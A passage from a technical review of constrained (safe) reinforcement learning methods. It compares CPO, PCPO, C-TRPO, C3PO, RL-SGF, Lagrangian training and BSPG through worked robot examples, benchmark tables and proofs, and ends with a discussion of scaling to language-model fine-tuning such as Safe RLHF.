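where $\Delta_R$ is the TRPO step. The matrix $L$ defines "nearest". Setting $L=H$ measures distance by the change in behaviour, and setting $L$ to the identity measures plain distance between parameters.

In the three-parameter example, the TRPO step $(0.80, 0.53, 0.27)$ breaks both limits. The table compares four ways of respecting them. (The C-TRPO step is explained below.)

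| Method | Step | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO step, shortened to fit | (0.20, 0.13, 0.07) | 0.93 |
| C-TRPO | (0.16, 0.22, 0.33) | 1.25 |
| PCPO | (0.20, 0.50, 0.27) | 1.87 |
| CPO | (0.20, 0.50, 0.84) | 2.44 |

PCPO gains less than CPO because it leaves part of the trust region unused. Its step has a length of 0.60, while CPO uses the full length of 1 by moving further along the unrestricted parameter.

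For several limits, Yang and colleagues suggest projecting onto each limit in turn and repeating. One pass is enough when the cost gradients are at right angles, as they are here. In the earlier example of two opposed costs, each projection undoes part of the previous one. Each round of two projections shrinks the gap to 64% of its previous size, so closing about 99% of it takes ten rounds. The rounds require no new data, but the final step has length 1.80, well outside the trust region.

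PCPO has no separate recovery mode, so its projection removes the whole linearised violation at once, however large, and can take the policy outside the trust region. One example is the hospital robot that starts by using the short route in 90% of its runs, with a single parameter setting the log-odds of doing so. CPO needed ten or eleven updates to bring this policy within its limit on restricted seconds. One PCPO update reduces the share of short-route runs to 0.7%. The robot then uses almost 210 watt-hours, over the energy limit of 200, although the linear approximation predicted 195.

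Yang and colleagues state that PCPO needs no line search, though OmniSafe's version includes one. For a policy within its limit, they prove the same worst-case bound as CPO's, assuming a convex feasible set. For a policy over its limit, the bound weakens as the violation grows, even with a smaller trust region.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on the Gather and Circle tasks from the first CPO experiments and on two traffic tasks. In one of the traffic tasks, the policy controls lights that may stay red for at most seven seconds at a time. On average, PCPO violated the constraints less than a third as much as earlier methods and got about 15% more reward. For the same improvement in reward, CPO accumulated 66 times as much violation as PCPO on the point robot's Circle task and 15 times as much on its Gather task.

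However, every method in these tests had a KL cap of 0.0001, a hundredth of the usual 0.01. The smaller cap makes each of CPO's recovery steps a tenth as long but doesn't limit PCPO's projection, so it favours PCPO when a policy has to recover.

### A trust region that narrows near a limit

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build the limits into the trust region itself. Let $m_i$ be the slack in cost $i$ and $A_i$ the predicted rise in that cost. Their method, C-TRPO, maximises the reward surrogate subject to

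$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)+\sum_i\beta_i\Big[A_i-(m_i-A_i)\log\frac{m_i}{m_i-A_i}\Big]\le\delta.$$

The left-hand side is infinite if any predicted cost exceeds its limit. The bracket is zero when the cost stays the same and grows as the cost approaches the limit. With $\beta_i=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, a cost that is 5 below its limit can rise by at most 0.31 in one update, and a cost that is 0.1 below its limit can rise by at most 0.04. As $\beta_i$ approaches zero, the update approaches CPO's.

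The bracket has the same units as the cost. If the designer measures energy in joules instead of watt-hours, the energy term becomes 3,600 times larger, so the designer has to choose each $\beta_i$ to suit its cost. Milosevic and colleagues also consider a logarithmic version, which depends only on the fraction of the slack that a step uses, but they chose the version above because it performed better.

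C-TRPO still needs a backtracking line search, because it computes a step by replacing the left-hand side with a quadratic, and the resulting ellipsoid can extend past a limit. In the three-parameter example, the proposed step raises $x$ by 0.255, but the limit is 0.2. The search shortens the increase to 0.204, which is still too large, and then to 0.163, which it accepts.

The method's safety theorem covers an idealised version that updates the policy continuously, using exact gradients. If it starts from a safe policy, this version never leaves the feasible set, and it converges to the best feasible policy. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent every policy, as a table of action probabilities can, and that every policy visits every state.

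Since the practical version can leave the feasible set, it has a recovery step that lowers only the cost. After a violation, the cost has to fall to 80% of the limit before training can optimize reward again. For the hospital robot, whose limit is 5 restricted seconds, that means getting down to 4. This rule alone doesn't explain C-TRPO's results, because C-TRPO without it violated the limits less than CPO did with it.

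Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. The table shows two of the tasks. "Total excess" is the sum of the amounts by which the policies exceeded the limit of 25 throughout training. The PID Lagrangian method damps the swings in its multiplier.

| Method | Ant: reward | Ant: final cost | Ant: total excess | Point, goal: reward | Point, goal: final cost | Point, goal: total excess |
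|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3,107 | 25.1 | 1,324 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 2,532 |
| PCPO | 1,710 | 17.7 | 251 | 18.8 | 28.9 | 2,674 |
| C-TRPO | 3,099 | 18.8 | 244 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 2,460 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3,002 | 20.8 | 2,774 | 18.5 | 28.4 | 4,095 |
| PID Lagrangian | 3,205 | 26.2 | 1,417 | 6.1 | 21.8 | 2,234 |

With the ant, C-TRPO cut CPO's total excess by more than 80% with almost no loss of reward. PCPO had similarly little excess but earned far less reward. On three of the four navigation tasks, C-TRPO's total excess was between 3% lower and 4% higher than CPO's, and it finished training over the limit, with a cost of 36.8 on the car's button task. Milosevic and colleagues describe C-TRPO as safe at the end of training, which is true of their average over all eight tasks but not of every task.

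### A moving penalty

The same researchers replaced the trust-region step with a penalty in a second paper. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, call the new method C3PO. It builds on PPO, which makes many small gradient steps on each batch and limits how far they can change the action probabilities by clipping the ratios in its objective. C3PO adds one penalty,

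$$\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;A-\min(m,\,wm)\big),$$

where $A$ is again the predicted rise in cost and $m$ the slack. With their setting of $w=0.05$, an update can use 5% of the slack before the penalty begins. If the hospital robot has 5 seconds of slack, its restricted time can rise by 0.25 seconds without penalty. When the policy is over its limit, $m$ is negative and the penalty applies until the update has removed the whole violation. C3PO therefore needs neither a line search nor a recovery mode.

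The *central path* in the title is a curve from optimisation theory. When a barrier keeps solutions away from the limits and gradually weakens, the successive solutions trace this curve through the inside of the feasible set to the constrained optimum. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy should stay near the curve because one that reaches a limit early may get stuck there at a low reward, like the merging car that creeps forward at its maximum permitted risk. In their plotted examples, C3PO ends with more reward than methods that oscillate around the limit, but they describe the examples as hand-picked.

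The designer again has to choose a weight, $\kappa$, which Milosevic and colleagues set to 30. They prove that if the problem is convex, any $\kappa$ above the limit's multiplier gives the same solution as a hard limit. Unlike with an ordinary penalty, the designer doesn't have to find the exact multiplier, but still has to know roughly how large it can get.

C3PO finished within the limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks, as did C-TRPO. (C-TRPO's results differ slightly from those in the first paper.) CPO met the limit on three tasks and a Lagrangian version of PPO on four. On the two tasks where C3PO exceeded the limit, its final cost was far too high, at 53.4 on the car's button task and 37.9 on the point robot's goal task. P3O, an older penalty method that is the same as C3PO with $w=1$, also finished within the limit on six tasks, but its reward on the racing car's circle task was only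 0.9, compared with 25.9 for C3PO.

### A small convex problem at every update

CPO's linear approximation of a cost can be too low. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a quadratic that is never below the true cost. Their method, RL-SGF, aims to be *anytime*: whenever training stops, the current policy should be safe. With $c$ for the cost minus its limit, each update solves

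$$\max_\Delta\;g^\top\Delta-\frac{1}{2h}\|\Delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha h\,c+b^\top\Delta+\frac1{2h}\|\Delta\|^2\le0.$$

The permitted steps form a ball, and the problem has a closed-form solution, so an update takes only a few dot products once the gradients are known. If the cost's curvature never exceeds $\ell$ and $h$ is below $1/\ell$, the quadratic term is at least as large as the true curvature requires. A permitted step then uses at most a fraction $\alpha h$ of the slack. (Mestres and colleagues describe their constant as a bound on the slope of the cost, but the argument needs a bound on how fast the slope changes.)

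This also lets a policy keep moving when it is exactly on its limit, where CPO's line search can get stuck. If a sideways move of length 1 raises the cost by 0.05, RL-SGF with $h=10$ can offset the rise by also moving about 0.05 back from the boundary.

The safety guarantee requires enough episodes per update. If $n$ is the number of parameters and the current policy appears to be safe, the next policy is safe with probability at least $1-2p$ when the number of episodes $N$ satisfies

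$$N>\max\Big\{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(1/p)}{M^2},\;\frac{2n\,\sigma_g^2\log(n/p)}{M^2}\Big\},$$

$$M=\frac{(1-\alpha h)|c|+\frac12\big(\frac1h-\ell\big)\|\Delta\|^2}{1+\|\Delta\|}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the largest possible discounted total cost of an episode, and $\sigma_g$ is a similar bound for the estimated gradient. $M$ acts as the margin for error. As the policy approaches its limit and its steps shrink, $M$ approaches zero and the required number of episodes grows without bound. If the policy is already over its limit, a similar guarantee applies only when the violation is small compared with the squared length of the step.

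Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF on two simulated robots that had to reach a target on a flat map with five obstacles. For the simpler robot, $\sigma$ is about 32. If $M$ were 0.5, 90% confidence in one update would take about 25,000 episodes under the first condition alone, and the number required by the second condition also grows with the number of policy parameters, which is 800 here. The experiment used 100 episodes per update, so the guarantee doesn't explain the good results in the table. The table gives the average return at the end of training and the share of policies during training that were estimated to be safe.

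| Method | Simple robot: return | Simple robot: safe | Wheeled robot: return | Wheeled robot: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | −53.0 | 26.7% | −60.5 | 2.2% |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.5 | 85.4% | −60.7 | 83.3% |
| CPO | −41.3 | 99.88% | −61.5 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −40.0 | 99.96% | −48.0 | 99.83% |

CPO was almost as safe as RL-SGF. The comparison puts CPO at a disadvantage on reward, because Mestres and colleagues replaced $H$ with the identity matrix, so CPO measured steps by plain distance between parameters and lost the main advantage of a trust region. With only 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of RL-SGF's policies were unsafe, and Mestres and colleagues suggest that their bounds are conservative for this problem.

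RL-SGF avoids a line search only if the designer knows $\ell$. If the designer underestimates $\ell$, the quadratic can fall below the true cost, and the method does not check for this error later.

### Learning the penalty weights during training

Lagrangian training, which gradually adjusts a stored multiplier, is the most common alternative to CPO. Updating the multiplier doesn't require a line search, although TRPO-Lagrangian keeps TRPO's search to enforce the KL cap. The method works when the initial policy is unsafe and extends easily to several limits, each with its own multiplier.

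The multiplier rises only after a violation, so its starting value matters. In Mestres and colleagues' experiment, starting the multiplier at 4 instead of 0 raised the share of safe policies for the wheeled robot from 2% to 83%.

At the hospital's fork, the swings may continue because, with almost any multiplier, the best policy is to take one route all the time. While the multiplier is too low, the share rises past 25%. The multiplier then increases until it is too high, and the share falls again. The average policy over many updates may be close to the best mix even if the last policy is not.

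In the C-TRPO comparison, TRPO-Lagrangian ended training on the ant task within its cost limit, but its total excess over the limit during training was more than twice CPO's and eleven times C-TRPO's. Judged by final cost alone, it would look almost as safe as C-TRPO.

### Steering towards the limit from both sides

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that keeping a policy's cost below its limit can reduce reward, whereas most constrained methods treat any policy within the limit as acceptable. They prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, then every best feasible policy has a cost exactly at the limit. The proof uses occupancy measures to show that if a feasible policy's cost were below the limit, mixing in a little of a highest-reward policy would increase the reward and still meet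 the limit.

Their method, BSPG, separates each update into two parts:

$$\Delta=\alpha\Big[\,g-\frac{g^\top b}{\|b\|^2}\,b\;-\;\eta\,c\,\frac{b}{\|b\|+\varepsilon}\Big].$$

The first two terms remove the part of the reward gradient that changes the cost. The last term moves the cost towards its limit, lowering it when the policy is over the limit ($c > 0$) and raising it when the policy is under the limit ($c < 0$). The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the last term, $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update has no trust region, stored multiplier or line search.

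Raising a cost on purpose makes sense only if it also raises reward. Suppose the reward gradient in the three-parameter example were $(-3,2,1)$, so that lowering the first cost would also increase reward. BSPG would discard the −3 and then raise the cost. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that using the remaining slack improves reward only when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. It would be safer to use the last term only when they do or when the policy is over its limit.

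The theorem covers one limit and doesn't extend directly to several. At the fork, the best mix uses all 5 of the restricted seconds allowed but stays below the energy and collision limits. A method that steered every cost towards its limit would therefore have a target that no policy can meet.

Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and some regularity conditions, the cost converges to its limit from either side. They report that their method earned more reward and tracked the limit more closely than competing methods on one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task. In practice, a policy whose cost is right at the limit has no margin for estimation errors, so even small errors can put it over.

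### How the methods compare

The table counts products with $H$ for a problem with three limits, assuming ten iterations of conjugate gradients per run. CPO needs 40 such products.

| Method | Line search | Safe start | Several limits | Products with $H$ | Proven safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | None in the paper | Not needed | Alternating projections | 40, or 10 with plain distance | Loose bound for each update |
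| C-TRPO | Yes | Needed for the proof | One added term per limit | 10 | Throughout training, for the idealised version |
| C3PO | None | Not needed | One penalty per limit | 0 | None during training |
| RL-SGF | None | Safe or nearly safe | One limit only | 0 | Each update, with enough episodes |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | For the KL cap | Not needed | One multiplier per limit | 10 | None during training |
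| BSPG | None | Not needed | One limit only | 0 | At convergence, with exact gradients |

C-TRPO's computation barely grows with the number of limits. It adds each cost gradient to the matrix that defines the trust region and then runs conjugate gradients once, for the reward. CPO needs a separate run for every limit.

The experiments don't give a single ranking of the methods. C-TRPO, C3PO and the Lagrangian methods share eight tasks and a limit of 25, but PCPO's own tests used a much smaller trust region, and RL-SGF's used a simple map and a different kind of policy. Each task also had only one limit, so the table's claims about several limits rest on the methods' design. SDAC's tests on walking robots remain better evidence of how a trust-region method handles conflicting costs.

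### Language models and robot foundation models

Milosevic and colleagues distinguish *safe exploration*, where every policy during training must meet the limits, from *safe convergence*, where only the final policy must. They put language model fine-tuning in the second group. Harmful answers given during training usually don't reach users, so a method can allow violations before training ends.

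For example, *Safe RLHF* (2023) fine-tunes a language model with human feedback. It trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then uses a Lagrangian version of PPO to maximise helpfulness under a limit on expected harm. It does not use a line search to enforce that limit.

Part of the reason is the size of the models. For a network with 7 billion parameters, one vector of 32-bit numbers with an entry per parameter takes 28 gigabytes. Conjugate gradients keep about four such vectors in memory, and each product with $H$ requires differentiating twice through the whole network. Milosevic and colleagues report that C-TRPO scales poorly for similar reasons and is sensitive to large networks and batches. PPO is already a standard choice for fine-tuning language models, and a Lagrangian or penalty method only adds a term to PPO's objective. C3PO has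 not yet been shown to work at this scale, since its own tests used small simulated robots.

The line search would take much less compute than the step it checks. After PPO has finished its updates on a batch, the search could test points between the old and new parameters, and each test would require only forward passes on recorded data. But the tests would reuse the learned harm score, so if that model gives a harmful answer a low score, the search would accept an update that makes the answer more likely.

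Robot foundation models are large networks trained on data from many robots and tasks. When a designer fine-tunes one in a simulator, safe convergence may again be enough, and the same penalty and Lagrangian methods are the practical choice. On a real robot, violations during training can injure people, so the checks that language-model training leaves out become worth running. Training only a small added part of the network would make them easier to run. With 10 million trainable parameters, each vector takes 40 megabytes instead of 28 gigabytes, although every product with $H$ must still pass through the full network.
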